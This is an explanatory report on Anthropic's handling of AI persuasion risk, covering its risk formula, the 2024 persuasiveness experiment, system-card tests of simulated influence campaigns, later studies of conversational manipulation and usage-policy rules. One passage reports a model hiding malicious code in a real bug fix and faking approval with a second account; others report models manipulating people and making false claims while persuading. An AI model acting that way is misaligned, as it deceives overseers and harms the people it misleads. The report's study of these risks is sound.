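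Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

For example, a 1% probability, $1 trillion in harm and an unprevented share of one tenth would give an expected harm of $1 billion. Anthropic mostly described the factors in words such as "low" and "very low". Mowshowitz accepted the formula as true by definition but doubted that anyone could measure the factors.

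The February criteria do not specify whether Anthropic counts a threat's harm before or after safeguards, which affects which threats it prioritises. A risk that Anthropic already polices well might belong on the list if all its potential harm counts, but will rank lower if only the harm that safeguards fail to prevent does. The choice could make a considerable difference for influence operations, which Anthropic bans and monitors.

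Mowshowitz worried more broadly that the August report's concentration on three threats could crowd out the others. He had the same concern about Anthropic's definition of "severe" misalignment, which covers only misalignment that could contribute to one of its priority risks. Under that definition, misalignment that leads to some other disaster is not severe. Mowshowitz feared this wording would encourage people to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter.

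Anthropic's response to cyber risk suggests that crowding out is not inevitable. But dramatic test results made cyber risk hard to ignore, and a risk that grows gradually or leaves less visible evidence could be easier to overlook. Mowshowitz made a related objection to Anthropic's claim that its eight pathways to catastrophic misalignment were a sufficient basis for judging the risk. A developer that lists eight dangers and prepares for each has shown only that it can handle the dangers it thought of.

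Anthropic's list of priority risks already covers some persuasion, because the misalignment threat includes a model that manipulates its developer's staff. In reviewing the February report, Mowshowitz guessed that if Claude Opus 4.6 ever caused a catastrophe through sabotage, it would use persuasion and social engineering (tricking people into granting access or approval) rather than a long series of technical feats. In a small example from one of the July runs, the model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for a public software project, then used a second account to make it look as though someone else had approved the change. Anthropic counted the episode towards misalignment because nobody had told the model to attack a real project.

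## Anthropic's 2024 experiment on how persuasive its models are

The persuasion footnote that Anthropic removed from its policy in February 2026 linked to one study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which Anthropic published on 9 April 2024. Esin Durmus and five colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a claim, showed them a short argument for it, and then asked again. Arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, the company's most capable model at the time, shifted opinions about as far as arguments written by humans.

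Anthropic has released several generations of models since then, so the scores are weak evidence of what Claude can do today. But they are the only evidence Anthropic cited when it explained why persuasion had no threshold.

The researchers gave two reasons for studying persuasion. Businesses, health workers and politicians all rely on it, so measuring it gives a rough idea of how closely models match people at an important skill. It may also be linked to misuse, such as spreading disinformation or talking people into acting against their own interests.

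### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as content moderation, ethical guidelines for space exploration and the proper use of AI-generated content. They reasoned that opinions on fiercely debated issues would be harder to change. For each topic they wrote two opposing claims, 56 in all, including "emotional AI companions should be regulated".

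They then randomly assigned three people to each claim and asked each to defend it in about 250 words. The writers could argue however they liked, and they knew the most persuasive writer would earn a bonus. Five Claude models wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims. Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku were compact models, which are faster and cheaper to run. Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus were larger.

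A model may argue better under some instructions than others, so the researchers used four prompts:

| Prompt | What the model had to write |
|---|---|
| Compelling case | An argument to convince someone undecided, sceptical or opposed |
| Role-playing expert | An argument in the role of an expert persuader, mixing appeals to emotion, logic and credibility |
| Logical reasoning | An argument built on convincing logic |
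| Deceptive | An argument that could include invented facts, statistics and sources |

Each reader first rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support) without seeing any argument. The reader then read one argument in favour of the claim and rated it again. The persuasiveness score is the difference:

Persuasiveness = rating after − rating before

Suppose a reader gives the claim about AI companions a 3, reads an argument by Claude 3 Opus, and then gives the claim a 5. That reader's score is 5 − 3 = 2. Three people rated each argument. If the second reader moved from 4 to 5 and the third stayed at 6, the argument would score (2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1. The researchers averaged these scores across all the arguments from each source and, for the models, across the four prompts. The experiment had 3,832 participants.

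As a control, the researchers showed people arguments Claude 2 wrote against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. The average change in people's ratings was close to zero. If these ratings had moved as well, inattention or random answers might have explained the other results.

That control is less useful for detecting people who change their answers to please the researchers. A participant might politely raise their rating of a claim about space ethics but would probably not deny that water freezes at 0°C. Anthropic acknowledged that some people may have exaggerated their change of mind because they wanted to seem persuadable or thought the task required it. A stricter control would have shown people an irrelevant text between two ratings of the same debatable claim.

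### What the researchers found

Within each size class, every new generation of Claude scored higher than the one before. Claude 3 Opus had the highest score of the five models and Claude Instant 1.2 the lowest. The researchers said that larger and more capable models tended to be more persuasive.

Five models are too few to show what caused the trend, because new generations usually differ in training as well as size. Size may not have been the main cause. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (2024), a study of 25,982 Americans and ten policy issues from that same spring, suggests a limit to how much more persuasive extra size can make a single message.

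The human writers scored highest overall, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. It could easily have been due to chance, though the test may also have missed a small real difference. The writers were not necessarily trained in persuasion, and the researchers acknowledged that experts might have outperformed both them and the models.

Anthropic noted that two earlier teams had already found GPT-3, a much older OpenAI model, roughly as persuasive as human writers. Bai and colleagues had tested it on six controversial issues in 2023, and Goldstein and colleagues had compared its propaganda with existing human propaganda. Anthropic mainly added a comparison across model generations, which suggested that persuasiveness would keep rising unless something changed.

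The deceptive prompt persuaded people most overall. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetorical and emotional language, even when the evidence was false. The researchers suggested that readers may not always check what they are told, and that this may be linked to the spread of misinformation.

This result makes the headline comparison harder to interpret. Anthropic averaged the deceptive arguments with the others, so each model's score mixes fair persuasion with manipulation. Claude 3 Opus matched the human writers on average across four prompts, and it may have outperformed them when allowed to lie. A propagandist would choose whichever prompt worked best, so the score on the best prompt would have been more relevant to a threshold than the average.

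### Why the score did not measure danger

Anthropic was cautious about applying the results outside the laboratory. The experiment tested single messages, but people often change their minds over the course of a conversation, in which the persuader can answer their objections. The researchers thought a more interactive test might produce higher scores, and said they were working on one. Their choice of topics probably raised the scores, because an argument that shifts someone's view of space ethics by a point might not shift their view of abortion at all.

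The scale may have hidden some of the effect. People tend to stay close to their first answer, and most participants either did not move or moved up by one point. Averages also hide how the change is distributed, which would matter a great deal to someone worried about radicalisation. An argument scores 1 whether it moves three readers by one point each or moves one of the three by three points and the other two not at all.

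The experiment's biggest limitation was that it measured only what people said. The researchers did not follow participants afterwards, so they did not know whether the new opinions lasted or whether anyone acted on them. They thought one message on such a topic was unlikely to change anyone's behaviour.

In an election, that gap could determine whether a model was dangerous. Suppose a campaign reaches two million voters. If it persuades one in 500 to switch from the opponent to its own candidate, 4,000 votes move and the margin between the two changes by 8,000. If it persuades only one in 50,000, the margin changes by 80. The experiment measured an average shift in survey answers on topics nobody was voting about, which is compatible with either outcome.

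### The ethical limits on testing harmful persuasion

Some of these gaps are hard to close ethically. Anthropic said that studying persuasion "in the wild" might require experiments with AI-generated disinformation campaigns, and it considered the risk of real harm unacceptable.

Researchers can avoid this problem more easily when they study biological weapons. In the trial that Deloitte graded for Anthropic, participants only drafted a plan, and the result was useful without anyone making a pathogen. Persuasion experiments can't stop before the harm begins, because the change in someone's mind that researchers want to measure is also the first part of the harm. If the experiment works, a participant may go home believing something false.

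Researchers can correct false claims at the end of an experiment, but then they cannot learn whether the false belief would have lasted or affected what the person did. They can choose low-stakes topics, but people may be less careful about those than about their vote or their savings. Both precautions make the experiment safer but less like the situation a threshold would be meant to cover.

Researchers can still run better experiments within these ethical limits. They can try to persuade people to do something harmless, such as sign a petition, and count how many do it. They can also study real influence campaigns after the fact. Anthropic itself called for research on whether AI arguments affect decisions and actions. Nobody had measured the worst case because doing so would be unethical, but researchers could still learn more than they knew in 2024.

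### What a threshold would have needed

To base a threshold on the 2024 scores, Anthropic would have had to pick a number, such as an average shift of 1.5 points, and explain why the danger increased at that point. The experiment gave no reason to choose 1.5 over 1 or 3.

Matching human writers would be an arbitrary threshold for harm, since propagandists can already hire people. The researchers did not measure a model's advantages in cost, speed or range of languages. They also did not test people who edited a model's drafts, as many propagandists probably would. To estimate uplift, they would have had to compare what a campaign could achieve on the same budget with and without the model.

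Anthropic would also have needed a test it could repeat for each new model, and recruiting thousands of people every time would have been slow. The researchers tried using models in place of human readers, but the models' ratings did not correlate well with people's. They suspected that models favoured their own arguments, agreed too readily with whatever they read, or did not understand social situations well enough to judge.

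A lack of suitable safeguards was a smaller obstacle. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic set a threshold for helping state weapons programmes before it had worked out the safeguards in detail. It promised only to specify the safeguards for any threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. It could have done the same for persuasion if it had known what level of ability to set as the threshold.

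### Later tests in Anthropic's system cards

By 2026, Anthropic was also testing whether its models could run whole influence campaigns. It reports the results in its system cards, the testing and safety documents it publishes with new models.

Anthropic introduced the campaign test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Testers gave the model control of accounts on simulated social media platforms with moderators and opponents who pushed back. In one scenario, the model had to use fake grassroots activity to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate. In the other, it had to find a country's social divisions and inflame them. Testers used versions of the models with reduced safety training.

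Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the 70 success criteria in the voter suppression scenario and 42.1% in the polarisation scenario. The older Claude Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most steps, and outside evaluators got similar results. With its full safety training, the model generally refused from the start and completed almost nothing. In a 2026 update on its election safeguards, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were the only models to complete more than half the tasks without safeguards.

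Anthropic changed the test in July for Claude Opus 5, so later scores are not comparable with those from April. The new version simulates a campaign lasting several weeks, with obstacles such as account bans and limits on posting. Each model attempts each scenario eight times at each of three levels of difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the median scores at the hardest level, again for versions with reduced safety training:

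| Model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Anthropic's capability levels for this risk are in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document on its legal duties. To reach Tier 2, the higher level, a model must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

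Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The model scored at or near the test's maximum, so the test no longer clearly separated models close to the threshold. Claude also simulated the people the model was supposed to influence, and Anthropic pointed out that only human participants can show whether someone has come to trust a model or whether a new belief lasts.

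The 2024 experiment supports Anthropic's second reason, since models had proved poor substitutes for human readers. Newer models may be better substitutes, but strong results against simulated people are still weak evidence about real ones. Poor results are equally weak evidence that a model is safe, because real people could be easier to manipulate. A model also gets credit on the test for the practical work of running a campaign, such as recovering from account bans, which it could do well even if its posts convinced nobody.

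Anthropic responded to the result by continuing to strengthen its safeguards and developing a more realistic test. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had replaced by September 2026, an inconclusive result was enough to require stronger protection against the risks the policy covered. That rule never applied to persuasion.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 placed that model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1 on the campaign test. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the system card for Anthropic's next model and listed malicious influence campaigns among its topics. A test that settled whether a model had reached Tier 2 would need human participants, and its effects on them would be harder to justify the more closely it resembled a real campaign.

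## What later experiments show about AI persuasion

Until February 2026, Anthropic's only stated reason for having no persuasion threshold was that the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood". That was easy to defend when the company first wrote it, probably in October 2024, because its own experiment that year had tested only single written messages and recorded only what people said immediately afterwards. Researchers have since tested whole conversations, compared models with expert human persuaders, counted real donations and petition signatures, and followed up with participants months later. They now know a good deal about what a model can do once someone is talking to it, but far less about how many people would have such a conversation outside a paid experiment, which matters at least as much to how much harm AI persuasion could do.

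### How far a conversation moves people

In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated political statements from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a model that tried to persuade them of one side, and then rated the statements again. The team compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points on average. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they typically stayed for seven, or about nine minutes.

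A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and the difference was 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. Anthropic's 2024 test of single messages therefore probably understated what models could do, as the company had suspected. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither conversation nor tailoring a message to its reader was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg's team had a much larger sample, so it was more likely to detect a difference of three or four points.

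People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish national elections. Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers told the model to be respectful and rely on facts, and 2,306 people took part in the US experiment.

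Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking for about six minutes with a model that argued for her. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that this was roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump model moved a little over two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because most Americans already knew a lot about Trump.

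Nature Asia (2025) cautions that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real politics. Participants in all three countries knew that the model would try to persuade them, which may have made them more resistant than they would be to a disguised campaign. But the researchers also paid them for their attention, which a real campaign can't count on getting.

### What makes one model more persuasive than another

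Anthropic's 2025 policy relied partly on growth in effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities, but computing power is a poor guide to how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The most likely cause is a change in how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training on text.

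The team also showed how cheaply someone could make a model more persuasive. It trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds, had the first model draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A threshold in Anthropic's policy would apply only to Anthropic's models, so it would not stop a propagandist from using this method on a free one.

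Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, though many people had expected this to be the main danger. Telling models to use facts and evidence made more difference. Those models moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that simple instruction.

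The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model optimised in every way they had tried would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

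The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on elections, told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment, however, the deceptive prompt worked best. Making things up may help more in a 250-word message, where the argument can rest on one striking statistic, than in a long conversation full of claims.

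A model can mislead many people without using a recognisable trick or being instructed to deceive, which complicates any test for manipulation. Commenting on the election experiments, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai saw a risk of models "spreading uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because a model may have more information about one side's case than the other's.

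### Models against skilled human persuaders

Early comparisons between models and human persuaders had conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to differences in context between the experiments.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for successful persuasion, which gave them a reason to try hard. They recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with either Claude or a human persuader. The persuader had to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others.

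People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, people chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. Those last two figures overstate the effect of the deception because they include mistakes people would have made without any advice. Participants who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Misleading advice lowered that to 62.4% when it came from a person and to 55.1% when it came from Claude, a drop about twice as large.

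Deceiving participants in the quiz was ethically acceptable because they could lose only a little money. Participants also learned as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about a point with each question. Participants who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one trusted it less afterwards. Voters may not learn so easily, because political claims are usually harder to check than quiz answers.

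The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary survey participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against stronger opponents. The opponents included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours each at the team's expense, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

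The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a training tool that showed what the model would have said at any moment in their earlier conversations. After about eight hours of practice with it, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind.

The models lost their advantage over trained debaters only when the team held them to roughly human length and speed. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while a model wrote 294 words almost instantly. The models' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they can fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

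If the number of claims explains the advantage, that advantage may not carry over to every kind of influence campaign. A fake account that posts two sentences at a time has no room for 37 claims, so a model might write those posts no better than a good human propagandist. The model would still write them faster and for less money, but none of these experiments tried to measure speed or cost.

Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model in the study. Anthropic has since released several more capable models, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of them.

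### Whether people act on what they hear

Changing someone's opinion does little harm until they act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 UK adults, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

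The methods that were best at changing opinions did not win the most signatures. The researchers found almost no correlation between the two effects, either across 15 combinations of models and instructions or across eight persuasion strategies. With so few data points, they could have missed a moderate correlation, but other results also suggest that the two effects are separate. Concentrating on facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. The models mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it.

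A threshold based on opinion scores could therefore miss part of the danger. Someone who wanted to bring an angry crowd onto the streets would only need to get people who were already angry to act, and the model best at that might have an unremarkable score for changing minds.

The team that tested the debaters also ran an experiment with real money, in which Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and Claude raised it by about 21p.

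Because ballots are secret, Lin and colleagues relied on stated voting intentions. In the American experiment, a pro-Harris conversation raised the share who intended to vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and a pro-Trump conversation raised his share by 1.4. The conversations also made supporters of the promoted candidate slightly more likely to say they would vote. In Canada, a conversation raised support for Mark Carney by 5.0 points. Support for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points when the model could use facts and by 2.5 when it had to avoid them.

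Donating a few pence or signing a petition takes little money or effort. The experiments do not show whether a conversation could persuade someone to empty a bank account or take part in violence.

### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

Most of these studies measured efficacy but not propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between two funds, or chose between two invented health supplements. Some discussed the choice with a model that had a hidden goal, and others read cards that favoured one side.

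The researchers measured propensity by counting replies that contained at least one of eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of these tactics when the researchers told it to manipulate. 8.8% still did when they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

They reported efficacy as an odds ratio. Among people who began on the opposite side from the one the cards favoured, 174 changed sides and 379 did not. Among those who talked to the model without instructions to manipulate, 232 changed sides and 276 did not. Dividing one set of odds by the other gives:

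Odds ratio = (232 ÷ 276) ÷ (174 ÷ 379) ≈ 1.83

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the model did no better than the cards. With instructions to manipulate, the model did so more than three times as often, but its odds ratio was 2.10, not significantly different from the 1.83 without those instructions.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, so these tactics may have backfired. They were more likely to change their minds where the model disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeal did not cause the resistance.

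The effect also depended heavily on the subject. When the model was instructed to manipulate people about investments, their odds of becoming more committed to their first choice were 4.8 times those of people who read the cards. On health supplements, the model had almost no such effect, and without instructions to manipulate, it did worse than the cards. A developer that tested only health advice might conclude that the model was harmless.

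Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to commit to an action or give up money. The researchers pooled their experimental groups for these comparisons, so the differences may partly reflect how willing people in each country generally are to sign or donate. Even so, the differences are a good reason not to assume that a result from the UK applies in India, and most of the other large studies used only British participants.

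Propensity is much the easier of the two to measure, because a computer can count tactics in a transcript. But the language model that Akbulut and colleagues used to identify the tactics agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples and with human reviewers on only 57% of a set made up largely of difficult ones. A rule allowing at most one manipulative reply in ten would therefore depend heavily on how the software classified borderline cases.

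The study also covered only a model that manipulates the person it is talking to. The researchers did not test a model that writes material for someone else's influence campaign, which is how the propaganda offices described in Anthropic's reports have used Claude.

### From a conversation to an election

Most of the persuasion wears off. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 British study kept between 36% and 42% of the original change. In the American election experiment, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). In the study that tested the debaters, the models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, five to ten months after the conversations. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers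 gave people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect on donations either.

A campaign's effect on an election depends on how long persuasion lasts, but also on how many people it reaches:

Lasting switches = voters × share reached × share of those who switch × share of switches that last

Suppose a country has 10 million voters and a campaign gets 2% of them to talk with a model. If 4% of those people switch candidates and a third of the switches last until polling day, the campaign gains about 2,700 votes. These inputs are invented, although 4% is within the range of changes in voting intention that Lin and colleagues measured. The table changes one or two inputs at a time.

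| Case | Reached | Switch | Switches that last | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 4% | One third | 2,700 |
| Model twice as persuasive | 2% | 8% | One third | 5,300 |
| Conversations on polling day | 2% | 4% | All | 8,000 |
| Conversations many months earlier | 2% | 4% | One seventh | 1,100 |
| Wider reach | 30% | 4% | One third | 40,000 |
| Wider reach, many months earlier | 30% | 4% | One seventh | 17,000 |

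In a close election, 2,700 votes could be enough. In most elections, even 40,000 would not be.

A test of a model's persuasiveness informs only the third input. Doubling that input doubles the result, but a doubling would be unusually large. The optimised model that Hackenburg and colleagues described in 2025 was only about 70% more persuasive than the average of those they tested. Reach can vary far more. With the same model, a campaign might get one voter in a thousand to talk to it, or one in three. The campaign also chooses the timing, and the same conversations gain seven times as many votes on polling day as they do many months before.

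There are reasons to expect reach to be low. All three large British studies warn that it may be hard to get people into long conversations with a persuasive model without paying them. In the study with the debaters, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, a long time to discuss policy with a stranger. Platforms also try to keep out fake accounts. Suspicion may limit the effect on those who do take part. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, it persuaded them less if they thought it was politically biased.

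But reach could grow quickly. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so the companies that run those chatbots already have an audience. If a popular assistant leaned towards one candidate, by design or by accident, a reach of 30% would not be far-fetched, although many of its conversations would never touch on the election.

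Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns capture a little of this, since they test whether a model can recover from account bans. They can't show how many real people would reply, how well a real platform would defend itself, or what a rival campaign would do. If both sides used equally persuasive models and reached the same number of people, much of the effect could cancel out.

### What a threshold would still lack

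Anthropic could now write a persuasion threshold that researchers know how to test, such as whether a model persuades people better than professionals do. Claude Opus 4.6 had already met that threshold by the spring of 2026, and no catastrophe followed. Anthropic would have learned from the test that its model was highly persuasive, but not whether it was dangerous.

These tests are also slow. The experiments with debaters and canvassers ran from October 2025 to May 2026. By the time the researchers contacted participants again in September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Because the methods are public, a company could run a smaller study before each release, but it would learn how long the effects last only after the model was in use.

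A larger limitation is that the experiments measure whether people change their minds, not whether they are harmed. If a model gives a voter accurate information and the voter switches candidates, the model has probably helped the voter, yet the switch counts the same in the table as if the model had lied. The harm also depends on what the conversation replaces. A partly inaccurate discussion with a model may leave someone better informed than the advertisement or rumour they would otherwise have seen. The experiments also test one person at a time, so they can't show what happens to a country's trust in its elections when millions of people suspect they are talking to machines.

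Anthropic's biological weapons trial left a similar gap, but the gap matters less there because a single successful attack could kill a very large number of people. A persuasive model has to succeed with thousands or millions of people to do comparable harm, so an estimate that excludes how many people it reaches omits most of what determines the harm.

The phrase "not yet sufficiently understood" therefore no longer fits how well models persuade people in conversation, though it still fits how much damage that ability could do to a society. Better tests of models won't be enough to determine the damage. Researchers would also need evidence from real campaigns about how many people they reached and what those people did afterward, and much of that evidence is held by the platforms and AI companies whose services the campaigns use.

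## How Anthropic handles election misuse and influence operations

Propagandists use Claude, so Anthropic has some evidence about real campaigns that the persuasion experiments lack. In September 2026 it described nine influence operations that it had banned from its services, and most of the content it found had drawn little or no genuine audience. Anthropic caught these operations without a capability threshold, relying instead on a list of forbidden uses, tests of whether Claude refuses them, software that looks for violations, and investigators who close accounts. These measures target deception and do little about open and honest persuasion, however effective it becomes.

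### What the Usage Policy forbids

Under the rules in force since 12 November 2026, Anthropic forbids customers from running fake personas, accounts or news outlets that mislead people about who is speaking or how many people share a view. Customers may not hide who sponsors a message meant to sway the public or officials. They also may not build or sell tools for such campaigns. This rule matters because several of the operations Anthropic has caught were businesses with paying clients.

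Anthropic had already banned this activity through rules in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The 2026 update gathered those rules into one section that covers both commercial and political deception. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) highlights a rule that bars customers from setting up networks of supposedly unconnected sites so that search engines and chatbots will repeat their claims.

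The policy has a separate section on elections. Customers may not impersonate a candidate or an election authority, spread false information about candidates or voting procedures, or use deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. They may send automated messages to large numbers of voters only if they don't conceal that a machine produced them. The policy's rules on impersonation allow clearly labelled parody and satire.

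A campaign can ask Claude for the most persuasive speech it can write, provided the speech is truthful and the campaign presents it under its own name.

### How the political rules changed

Anthropic's rules used to be much stricter. In its June 2024 policy, Anthropic forbade customers from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, soliciting votes or donations, or lobbying officials. Using Claude to write a leaflet for a school board candidate broke the rules, even if everything in it was true.

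Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained why the company dropped its broad ban on political uses. Anthropic had thought the ban appropriate while the effects of AI-generated content on democracy were unknown, and it still took those risks seriously. But users complained that the ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic banned only political uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or targeted voters, for example by tailoring appeals to individual profiles.

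Anthropic loosened its election rules again in November 2026. As Rijo reported, campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. Some limits on personal data remain, such as a rule against using private information without permission.

| In force from | Open campaigning | Personalised voter targeting | Deceptive campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Banned | Banned along with all campaigning | Banned |
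| September 2025 | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| November 2026 | Allowed | No general ban | Banned, in more detail |

The later change may not make campaigns much more persuasive, since personal information about the listener added very little in the largest experiment on AI persuasion. It could still help a campaign decide whom to contact, which may help more than a better argument if the aim is to get existing supporters to vote.

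The 2025 change matters more for the question of a threshold. The old ban was a crude precaution against persuasion itself, and Anthropic dropped it while its models were becoming more persuasive. A party could now put a clearly labelled Claude chatbot on its website to argue for its candidate, which is close to the set-up that shifted voters in the recent election experiments.

Anthropic had good reason to change the old rule, because it mainly restricted honest users. Someone running 200 fake accounts was already breaking other rules, and one more was unlikely to deter them. Restrictions triggered by a persuasion threshold could have the same fault if they applied to everyone who wanted help with an argument.

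### What Anthropic asks of Claude itself

The Usage Policy governs customers. A separate document, Claude's constitution, describes how Claude should behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not to exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also gives a rough test: Claude is probably manipulating people if it would be uncomfortable telling them how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset when they found out.

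Anthropic wants Claude to give different political viewpoints equal depth and rigour. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) traces this principle to the constitution. The company rewards balanced answers in training and repeats the instruction in the system prompt, the text Claude receives at the start of each conversation in the app. Before each release, it tests whether the model treats prompts from across the political spectrum alike. A model that wrote pages for one side and a sentence for the other would score badly on this test. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

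This could prevent a lot of harm if hundreds of millions of people rely on chatbots for political information. It offers less protection against influence operations. The constitution's principles on honesty and manipulation apply to what Claude sincerely says in its own voice. When a user asks for a one-sided speech, Claude has to judge whether writing it would do harm, and a propagandist can hide the facts that would make the harm obvious.

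### How Anthropic enforces its rules

Anthropic starts by looking for weaknesses through what it calls policy vulnerability testing, working with outside experts to probe how its models handle topics covered by the Usage Policy. Experts can find problems nobody had thought to test for, but they can't repeat their work on every new model, so Anthropic also runs automated tests.

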